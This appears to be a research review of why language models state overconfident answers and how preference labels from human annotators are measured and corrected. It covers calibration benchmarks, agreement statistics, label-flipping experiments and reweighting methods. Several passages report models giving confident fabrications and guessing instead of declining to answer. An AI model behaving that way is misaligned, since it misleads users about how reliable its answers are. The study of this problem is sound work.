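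Research on models' internals suggests that their stated confidence is partly separate from their internal signal of accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy along one direction in models' internal activity. Stated confidence lay along another, almost unrelated direction (cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction). The researchers could raise or lower stated confidence by adding to the model's activity, and this technique carried over from base models to instruction-tuned ones. The mechanism for stating confidence therefore seems to exist before preference training, though these results don't show what determines how much confidence a model states.

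The GPT-3 series doesn't fit this explanation well, because it used more hedges than strengtheners after supervised training. Training may affect confidence expressed in words differently from confidence expressed in numbers. People often hedge in ordinary writing but rarely rate their own answers 3 out of 10, so a model has few examples of low ratings to copy.

Imitation can also pass on annotators' preferences. Developers often use answers from an existing chatbot as examples for a new model. If the older chatbot went through RLHF, the new model learns its confident style before anyone labels the new model's answers. To separate this effect from that of imitating people, researchers could train one model on answers written by people and another on an RLHF-trained chatbot's answers to the same prompts, then compare the models' stated confidence before any preference training. Training on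 a third set of examples, with hedges added wherever the model tends to be wrong, would show how far supervised training can correct overconfidence.

### Right-or-wrong rewards in reasoning training

Automatically checked rewards in mathematics and programming usually give nothing for "I don't know". This creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe, but it acts on the model directly, without annotators or a developer choosing between versions.

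The main evidence comes from AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of whether models decline questions that have no good answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results as showing that fine-tuning for reasoning can make models worse at declining and lead to confident fabrications. Xie and colleagues also list GRPO among the methods that cause overconfidence, which is consistent with this finding.

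ffrench-Constant's own results may seem to contradict this. GPT-5 was better calibrated at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. But those settings change how long a finished model reasons before answering. They leave its training untouched, so a model could lose calibration in reasoning training and recover some of it by thinking longer.

Because the checking program ignores tone, right-or-wrong training should discourage abstention but let stated confidence drift either way. Annotators' dislike of doubt, by contrast, pushes stated confidence up. An experiment could test this by giving a base model right-or-wrong training with no preference labels and measuring abstention, wording and stated numbers separately. If the model stopped abstaining, that would show that models can learn to guess without preference labels. If its wording also became more assertive, the case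 that annotators cause overconfidence would be considerably weaker.

### Leading models in 2026

The models in the before-and-after comparisons are all well behind the current frontier, and newer ones do much better on some measures. *ConfidenceBench*, from July 2026, asked 15 models for an answer and a probability on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. The rest required precise calculation, recall of a particular word in a famous book, or facts a model had almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

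The benchmark uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875 on average.

| Respondent | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
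| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Honest guesser | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, was underconfident on all four types of question. So a leading chatbot doesn't necessarily overstate its confidence when asked for a number, whatever its training labels were like.

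An accurate model can easily beat the honest guesser, though, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.173 by claiming 100% certainty on every question and 0.143 by claiming 82.7%. Its actual score of 0.103 shows that it could distinguish many of its right answers from its wrong ones. The human comparison is weaker because it rests on one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question.

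Good results on such tests may not carry over to other tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, published in October, tested six frontier models on attributing text to an author of a particular age. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed greatly and reliably between models, so a high score was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was correct.

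Users also don't usually ask a model for a numerical confidence. DeVilling imagines a model that reports 70% confidence in each of 50 answers and gets exactly 35 right, but words every answer as plain fact. The reported confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a reader who never asks for it gets no warning about the 15 mistakes.

AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, provides separate evidence on abstention. Its index rises with correct answers and falls with wrong ones. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were right only marginally more often than wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In a 2026 ranking, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 67.

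Most of that last gain seems to come from greater knowledge. If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the published accuracy figures allow an estimate of the rest.

| Model, at maximum effort | Right | Index | Wrong (estimated) | Neither (estimated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% |

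The share of wrong answers halved, while the share that were neither right nor wrong, including refusals to guess, stayed the same. When the newer model didn't have the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time. But a low error rate alone would be a poor goal. The model with the lowest hallucination rate in the earlier ranking was MiniCPM5-1B, which is too small to have achieved this by knowing the most.

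Newer model versions don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports that, without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. The change would have counted as an improvement under grading that scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know".

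## How the quality of preference labels is measured

A preference has no answer key. If an annotator prefers an answer that names Almaty as the capital of Kazakhstan, it is less obvious that she has made a mistake than if she had made the claim herself. Developers therefore check labels indirectly, by comparing an annotator's choices with other people's, with a trusted set of labels, or with her own earlier choices. These checks catch carelessness and confusion fairly well, but all of them can miss a dislike of hedges that most annotators share.

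### What would count as a mistake

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the standard for a good label depends on what developers want annotators to do, and distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, as a representative group whose decisions the developers have agreed to respect.

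The table applies these roles to an annotator who picks "It's definitely Almaty" over "I'm not sure, but I think it's Astana".

| Role | Is her choice a mistake? | Suitable check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extending the designers' judgment | Yes, if the designers would have picked Astana | Comparison with the designers' own labels |
| Evidence about facts | Yes, because Almaty isn't the capital | Agreement among annotators, or a reference work |
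| Evidence about public preferences | Not if she accurately reflects what people prefer | Whether the annotators represent the public |
| Authority | No outside standard makes it one | How the developer chose the group |

For the last two roles, Coyne advises against using either designers' labels or agreement scores to measure label quality. If the public is divided, annotators who represent it well should be divided too.

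Real projects often mix the roles. OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences", and their selection process favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, which is extension. In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne classifies as evidence. But OpenAI's instructions also told annotators to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without explaining whose idea of helpfulness to apply, so one annotator may guess at company policy while another follows her own taste. Coyne suspects that unclear instructions like these cause some of the low agreement in published datasets.

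Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and deciding on the annotators' role for each. This would help a great deal with confidence, because a single "which is better?" question combines matters of fact with decisions about how the model should sound. Whether Astana is the capital of Kazakhstan is a question of fact, but how tentative an answer should sound when the model is right 60% of the time is a design choice, or perhaps a matter for the public.

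Where a trusted set of labels does make sense, researchers can simply compare annotators' labels with it. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a more experienced team labelled a random 210 items that the regular annotators had also labelled. The regular annotators matched that team 91% of the time on average, and at least 84% of the time on every quality they rated. The researchers also planted attention checks and removed annotators who repeatedly failed them. Comparing the two teams' labels shows whether annotators have learned the guidelines, but it can't reveal a bias that both teams have.

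### Measuring agreement

Agreement between annotators is the most common measure, and the raw percentage flatters it. Two people who toss coins to choose between two answers will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports 63% agreement between researchers and annotators in Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness data. If both groups choose the response on each side of the screen about half the time, chance agreement is 50%. Kappa, which measures how far agreement rises from chance toward perfect, is then (0.63 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.26. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors gives a kappa of 0.46 on the same assumption.

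Much of the disagreement in such data may be about whether either answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers and could declare a tie. When two people disagreed about a pair, 63% of the time one had declared a tie and the other had picked an answer. When both picked an answer, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Without a tie option, annotators have to choose even when neither answer is clearly better, and hedging in an answer seems most likely to affect their choice in those cases.

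Correlation is a poor measure of agreement when people give ratings instead of choices, because it ignores differences in raters' averages. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports that three raters' scores correlated at about 0.17, which the researchers first took for low but positive agreement. But one rater averaged 4.35 and another 2.86. Krippendorff's alpha, which counts such differences as disagreement, was 0.014, about what chance would produce.

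Kappa has a weakness too. When annotators look for something rare, it can be low even if they agree on most items. In *BAIT* (2026), two people read 50 news articles for signs of various cognitive biases. One marked three articles for the bandwagon effect, and the other marked four. They agreed on 45 of the 50, yet kappa was only 0.23, because two people who marked that few articles at random would agree 87% of the time.

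Gwet's AC1 also corrects for chance agreement but estimates it differently. For a yes-or-no question, the estimate is 2 × m × (1 − m), where m is the average share of items marked "yes". Here m is 7%, so chance agreement is 13% and AC1 is 0.89. Agreement on the same 50 articles can look poor or very good, depending on the measure. The counts are more informative than either score, since they show that the annotators marked six different articles "yes" between them and agreed on one of those. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to these measures, therefore recommends reporting how common each label is, along with a confidence interval.

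Hosking and colleagues used AC1 to measure agreement among crowdworkers who checked answers for errors. They collected five duplicate annotations for 200 pairs and got 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual mistakes. They call both scores good and attribute the difference to checking a fact taking more work than spotting a refusal.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Those crowdworkers agreed reasonably well, but a similar group missed most of the factual mistakes that the authors found in assertive answers. These results are compatible because annotators who all miss the same mistake still agree with each other.

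In a hypothetical example, two annotators check 100 assertive answers, 25 of which contain a factual mistake. Neither annotator marks a correct answer as wrong.

| What they notice | Answers each one flags | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each notices 60% of mistakes, independently | 15 | 88% | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Each notices 20% of mistakes, independently | 5 | 92% | 0.16 | 0.91 |
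| Both notice the same 20% | 5 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The less careful pair gets the higher raw agreement and the higher AC1, because missed mistakes increase the number of answers that both annotators pass. Kappa is correctly higher for the more careful pair. But if both annotators catch only the blatant mistakes and miss every mistake written in a knowledgeable tone, all three measures are perfect even though 20 of the 25 mistakes go through.

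The same thing happens with preferences. Suppose two annotators compare hedged and plain answers that are otherwise equally good. Without any bias, they should agree half the time. If each picks the plain answer 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.64, which most researchers would take as a sign of high-quality data. If each picks it 55% of the time, they agree on 50.5% of pairs, which is practically indistinguishable from chance. Yet in the earlier worked example, strong training on a 55% tilt removed nearly all of a model's hedges.

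*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared an AI judge's ratings with those of two panels of human annotators. Both panels were reliable, scoring 0.79 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. The judge's ratings appeared strongly validated when compared with one panel's but were uncorrelated with the other's. The panels can't both represent human judgment in general, and their reliability scores don't show which to trust. The study covers one dataset and doesn't identify why the panels differed.

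A more direct check is to look for information the labels shouldn't contain. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) describes tests in which researchers train a model on the annotations and see whether it can predict something irrelevant. The practitioners interviewed for that paper didn't report running any. To test whether confident wording affects labels, researchers could take pairs in which an independent check found both answers correct, and try to predict the winner from hedges and strengtheners alone. A success rate well above 50% would show that tone, or something that goes with it, affects the labels. Calling that effect an error would still require deciding what the annotators' role is.

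### Asking the same person again

Other tests check whether each annotator chooses consistently. Researchers can show the annotator the same pair of answers again later, swap their order, or reword the question without changing its meaning. A choice that reflects a real preference should usually stay the same in all three cases.

Choices between model answers are only moderately stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If there were no ties, someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time would be expected to match their earlier choice at that rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. "Slightly better" choices were so unstable that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models. This makes the data cleaner but discards the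 close calls, where a small preference for confident wording would matter most.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) tested repetition and order together. People rated the similarity of two responses and later rated the same pair in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity. Rating similarity is a different task from choosing a favourite, and when a rating changed, the test couldn't show whether the repetition or the reversed order was the cause.

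Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the broadest case for such tests. They argue that many annotations don't record a preference at all, and sort responses into four types. They looked for examples in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found 44 cases in which one annotator had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

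| Type of response | Example | Scores from one annotator | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude: no real preference | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference: assembled on the spot | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact: misreading or confusion | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 | 4 |
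| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement with a claim about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 | 1 |

The counts cover only unstable ratings, so they don't show that 57% of all annotations are non-attitudes. The researchers also used the content of the exchange to classify each unstable rating, so their finding that every unstable rating of generic small talk was a non-attitude is close to true by definition.

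The measured rate of such instability depends heavily on what the researchers count. In their main analysis of PRISM, the same person gave near-identical items scores at least 15 points apart in 20% of 683 pairs. In a robustness check with a much larger pool of pairs, the figure was 55%.

Rewording a prompt had large effects on some ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The dataset included three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Three pairs are too few to show how often this happens with prompts in general.

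### Do inconsistent annotators change the result?

To find out whether instability matters after averaging, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a measure of inconsistency for each PluriHarms annotator. Three language models sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept the themes on which all three agreed. For each theme in which an annotator had rated at least five prompts, they calculated:

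inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of her ratings

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings within a theme are as scattered as her ratings overall. The researchers split the annotators at the median, and the more consistent half rated prompts an average of 13.19 points more harmful on a scale from 0 to 100. According to the paper, removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

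If this is right, the less consistent people lean towards leniency, so their inconsistency does not average out as random error would. But the ratio may partly reflect real differences in harm between prompts on the same theme, which can be large. Someone who gives 95 to everything that mentions self-harm will have a lower ratio than someone who gives 20 to a question about avoiding risks and 95 to a request for instructions, although the second person may be judging more carefully. Rating a whole theme as severe also raises a person's average, which could by itself produce some of the link between consistency and severity.

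The 18.6% should also be read with caution, because it isn't clear how it relates to the counts in the paper's appendix. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing from the consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing from the inconsistent half flipped it on 11. The counts do show that some verdicts flip whichever half is kept.

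Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would produce a better reward model. They found that age, education, politics and personality barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't rely on these traits to screen annotators in advance.

These results concern harm and values, and may not carry over to confident wording. Even if they do, consistency tests miss annotators who misunderstand the task in the same way every time, as the researchers acknowledge. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "sounds sure of itself" will still pick the Almaty answer when the question is repeated a week later or the answers switch sides on the screen.

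A variation on the reworded-item test could detect an annotator who chooses answers by their tone. Researchers could show her a hedged answer that Kazakhstan's capital is Astana and a plain answer that it is Almaty, then some days later show her the same pair with the hedge moved to Almaty. If she picks the plain answer both times, she is choosing by tone. That may be a reasonable way to guess if she doesn't know the capital, but her label then contains no independent evidence about which answer is right.

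Showing annotators some items twice is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items in a job of 10,000 annotations, at 50 cents each, would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to identify someone who clicks at random on easy pairs, but not to rank ordinary annotators, because a person whose true rate of repeating her choices is 68% will usually repeat anywhere from 10 to 17 out of 20.

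### Stress and fatigue

An annotator's judgments may also change over time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stress biases labels towards answers that offer immediate emotional support and validation. Annotators at one company share schedules, managers and distressing material, so their judgments could shift together, and agreement scores would then stay high. New labels from the same people wouldn't reveal the shift either.

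Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that psychological strain on annotators can affect preference labels. They propose a way to test this but have no results yet. Most evidence of such strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers. They suggest that strain could still affect preference labels because the same workers may move between the two jobs, or because the comparisons themselves may involve abuse and suicide. Their most direct prediction is that people who have seen more of this material will have a stronger preference for unconditional validation. Testing it requires records that only developers and their contractors hold. The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions.

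The proposed pilot would examine three versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, from successive stages of training. Each would answer 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral. The pilot would measure, among other things, hedges per 100 tokens, which should fall on distressing prompts but not on neutral ones. A positive result would only validate the measures. GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons used to train this model, so a change in Tulu's answers would be poor evidence of strain among human annotators.

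Fatigue might affect a model's confidence if tired annotators check fewer facts and rely more on tone. A developer could test for this by randomizing the order of pairs and comparing how often annotators prefer hedged answers in the first and last hours of a shift.

### Near-ties and hidden differences

When annotators split almost evenly on a pair, the Bradley-Terry model treats the answers as almost equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split can also mean that one answer is much better and few people noticed. Xing calls these pairs "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". The model behind the distinction is:

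log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The values are those a person would assign after taking everything relevant into account. Attention measures how much of that difference affects her actual choice. The default covers whatever sways her regardless of the difference, such as the order of the answers or a striking format. A preference for confident wording would fit here as well. With made-up numbers, the formula gives:

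| Pair | True difference | Attention | Default | Annotators who pick the better answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-tie | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 57% |
| Serious but hidden mistake | 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 57% |
| Hidden mistake in a confident tone | 3 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 45% |
| The same pair after a proper check | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 92% |

The near-tie and the hidden mistake produce identical labels because choices depend only on the combined total, so more labels cannot distinguish them. In the confident-tone case, more labels would make a developer more certain that the wrong answer is better. Even without a default, the minimum number of labels needed to establish which answer is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about 100 times as many labels.

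Uneven attention can also distort a ranking when every majority is correct. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B, and B is better than C. Suppose 60% of people choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C, where the difference is easy to see. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B. A carefully hedged answer could lose to a worse one in this way if its advantages take time to notice.

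Xing looked for signs of this in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. No single set of scores could reproduce 15,001 votes among 32 models. Cycles, in which model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. This supports the theory only weakly. Uneven attention would cause such cycles, but so would pooling votes from people with different tastes or on different subjects. The misfit was also small, and it was no longer statistically significant when Xing counted ties as half-wins.

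One remedy is to record how long annotators take to choose. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people decided which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices contained almost no information about the size of the difference, but their average response time fell from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds on the clearest pairs. Annotation platforms could easily collect such times, but they would probably not expose hidden mistakes, since someone who fails to notice a false statement may choose quickly and feel sure. A stronger test would give some annotators more time and a reliable source. A change from a 57% split to 92% would mean that the difference had been hidden, while a split that stayed near 57% would suggest that the answers were close.

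### Swapped choices

Wu tested whether people notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. After some choices, they saw the answer they had selected on a new page and were asked to give a reason. For four pairs per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one". Participants didn't object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

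In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant had chosen a hedged answer about the planet Venus. The page then showed a plainly worded answer that said Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Only part of the 91% clearly shows people defending a choice they hadn't made. Wu had language models trace each written reason to an answer, with some manual checks. In 21% of swaps, the reason matched the swapped answer, and these are the clear cases. In 34.5%, it matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, so that person apparently remembered the choice and didn't read the new page closely. In another 35.5%, the reason was too vague to trace ("Good response. I like it").

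The experiment is evidence against a common safeguard, asking annotators to explain their choices, because people can fluently explain a choice they never made. It doesn't show that 91% of labels are unstable, or even that any particular label is wrong. Participants had already made their real choices before they saw the swapped answers, and nobody swaps answers in ordinary annotation.

### How much damage wrong labels do

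Wu then measured how wrong labels affect two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion, by flipping a random share of the 160,800 training labels in the same dataset. On unaltered test pairs, Wu tracked pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher, and the reward margin, the average difference between the two answers' scores.

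The margin halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the small model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy changed little, falling by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped. Developers who monitor only accuracy could easily overlook this many wrong labels.

Random flips should shrink the margins between answers but keep the answers in the same order. For a pair that annotators would split 90/10, flipping 16.3% of labels reduces the best-fitting margin from 2.2 points to 1.2, which is close to what Wu observed. Accuracy depends only on the order, so smaller margins alone should not reduce it.

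Flipping labels changed the small model's rankings more than its accuracy. With 10% of its training labels flipped, the model picked a different winner in about 11% of test pairs than it did when trained on clean labels. Roughly 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so most of the changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure.

Which labels are wrong matters as much as how many are wrong. Wu ranked the pairs by reward margin and flipped the labels on either the 30% with the largest margins (the clear pairs) or the 30% with the smallest (the close pairs). Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the clear ones left it largely intact. The small model picked a different winner in 40% of test pairs after flips on close pairs, compared with 23% after flips on clear pairs.

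Wu argues that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs. In the Bradley-Terry loss, the size of the gradient on the score difference is 1 minus the probability the model already gives the label. This is 0.5 when the model scores both responses equally and 0.12 when it already scores the preferred response two points higher. Close pairs may also be the only ones that teach fine distinctions, while many others teach that a coherent answer is better than an incoherent one. The argument is incomplete because a flipped label on a clear pair initially produces an even larger gradient in the wrong direction, and Wu didn't test the explanation separately.

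The experiment was also harsher than real annotation because it reversed every close label, whereas people who can't tell two answers apart should get about half the labels wrong. Still, the result is a reason to worry about tone, which probably decides close pairs more often than clear ones. Close pairs will include near-ties and Xing's hidden differences. A wrong label on a near-tie does little harm, but a wrong label on a pair with a hidden mistake teaches the reward model to prefer a bad answer.

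Wu used best-of-N to test whether flipped labels also worsened the answers a user would get. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the one it rated highest from up to 64 of them. The reward model trained on unflipped labels then scored all the selected answers. Those it had selected itself scored 0.335 points higher than random ones. This gain shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and it disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The comparison favours the unflipped model because that model scored its own selections, and the scores also reflect any biases in the original labels.

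Every reward model's own scores kept rising with N, including the scores from the model trained on 50% flipped labels, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first few. A rising reward is therefore not evidence that the labels were good.

Wu flipped labels at random or according to how close the pair was, never according to tone. A reward model that learns to penalize hedges from biased labels may not lose accuracy, because the test labels normally come from the same annotators, so predicting their bias would raise its score.

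## Correcting the labels

Once developers know that their labels are biased against hedging, they can discard or reweight labels, adjust the loss, change how annotators choose between responses, or replace the annotators with AI judges.

### Changing the question

A tie button could stop tone from deciding close calls, depending on who presses it. Suppose 100 annotators compare a hedged answer with an equally good plain one, and 55 pick the plain one when forced to choose. With a tie button, 50 of them declare a tie. If those 50 would have split 30 to 20 for the plain answer, the remaining votes are 25 to 25, and the plain answer loses its lead. If they would have split evenly, the remaining votes are 30 to 20, so discarding the ties raises the plain answer's win rate from 55% to 60%. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer would keep it at 55%.

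Discarding ties is convenient because preference training needs a winner. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) remove them for that reason in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They interpret a tie vote as either uncertainty or indifference. A separate "don't know" button would distinguish "I couldn't check" from "these are equally good", and developers could send the comparisons that annotators couldn't check to someone with more time. Huang and colleagues worked with existing labels, so their results don't show how a tie button or a "don't know" button affects annotators' choices.

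Coyne's recommendation to ask about accuracy and style separately has some indirect support. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark in which judges identify correct answers, some with hedges added. Human judges went by correctness, not the hedges. But Hosking and colleagues also asked crowdworkers a separate question about factual errors, and the crowdworkers still missed most of the errors in assertive answers. One likely reason for the difference is that the benchmark's factual questions came with reference answers, while the crowdworkers had to look facts up themselves. So a separate question may stop annotators from marking down hedges, but they also need a source to catch confident mistakes. To test this directly, researchers could give a random half of annotators the reference answer and compare the labels.

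Training and question wording can also change labels. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) gave people the same training but different questions. One question steered them towards judging behaviour by the rewards it collected, another by how far it fell short of the best available choice. Wu cites this work as evidence that simple changes in wording or display shift annotators' preferences. Instructions can therefore help correct labels, but they can also overcorrect, which OpenAI suspected was why InstructGPT hedged on questions with clear answers.

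### Telling annotators how good the model is

Annotators' choices may also depend on what they think the model can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a car that never drifts. If annotators prefer it because they assume perfect driving, training can lead an imperfect car to take that road and drift off the cliff.

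The researchers tested whether such beliefs affect labels by having 259 people compare videos of simulated driving. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

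People who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If there were no ties, a randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the good-driving group about two times in three. Neither group differed detectably from the control group. The analysis used only choices that people made with extreme confidence.

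In a separate simulation, an agent moving around a grid with cliffs sometimes moved at random. Labels usually worked best when the simulated annotators assumed the right amount of randomness. In one exception, an agent with 10% random moves scored 3.1 on average when annotators assumed none and 1.5 when they assumed 10%.

None of this involved text, but the idea applies well to hedging. An annotator can't judge from one answer whether "I'm not sure" is warranted, so she may reasonably mark the hedge down if she thinks the model is nearly always right. Developers could tell her that it gets 55% of questions like this one right. Dandekar and colleagues similarly recommend telling annotators about the model's known limitations and continuing to show them its current behaviour as training proceeds.

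A low accuracy figure could make annotators reward hedges on all answers, even ones they can see are right. Randomly assigning annotators different figures would show whether their tolerance for hedges tracks the model's accuracy or simply rises for all answers.

### Discarding the close pairs

The simplest way to correct existing labels is to discard some of them. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and measured the score gap between the two answers in each pair. They discarded the pairs with the smallest gaps and trained a new reward model on the rest. They argue that because most pairs have only one label, a pair that would split annotators 55 to 45 looks like a 100 to 0 split, and that this distortion is smaller when preferences are strong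 and similar in strength across pairs.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the one annotators had chosen.

| Model | All pairs | Random subset | Pairs with largest gaps | Share kept by gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 65% | 62% | 70% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 69% | 75% | 50% |

These are the best results from several subset sizes, which makes both kinds of subset look better, but filtering by gap also beat random selection at nearly every size. The discarded labels seem to have been poor. When GPT-4 relabelled 512 pairs, it agreed with the original label 83% of the time for the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, and less than half the time for the fifth with the smallest. This fits Wu's finding that wrong labels on close pairs do the most damage.

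Filtering by these gaps can work against hedging because they come from a reward model trained on the same labels. Suppose the model has learned to deduct 0.6 points for a hedge, and one answer in each mixed pair is otherwise better by one point. The gap is then 1.6 points when the plain answer is better, but only 0.4 when the hedged answer is better. A filter that discards pairs with gaps below one point keeps every mixed pair that the plain answer should win and removes every one that the hedged answer should win. If the labels follow those scores and the two cases are equally common, the filter raises plain answers' win rate in mixed pairs from 62% to 83%.

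Lin and colleagues checked for sycophancy and found that reward models trained on filtered data were generally no more sycophantic than those trained on random subsets, though the results fluctuated with the share of data kept. They did not check for hedging. Comparing how often hedged answers win before and after filtering would be an easy first step.

### Trusting some annotators more

Huang and colleagues use several people's votes on each pair to estimate which annotators are reliable. For each annotator, their method keeps a table of how often she votes for A, for B or for a tie when the true preference is A, when it is B and when it is a tie. The true preferences are unknown, so the method infers the likely one for each pair from the votes and the current tables, then updates the tables from those inferred preferences. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

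The method uses the tables to score each annotator's reliability, and it gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. With equally reliable annotators and the default scaling, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split gets 0.51. The method also discards any pair whose most likely true preference is a tie. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs, it labeled 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary voting.

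For Llama 3 8B trained with DPO, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. Removing the pairs annotators felt least sure about raised it only to 36.1%. Most of the gain came from estimating reliability. Using the raw agreement weights, which would give a 3–2 split a weight of only 0.03, erased the improvement. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the weaker training signal, but the result may also mean that contested pairs contain useful information.

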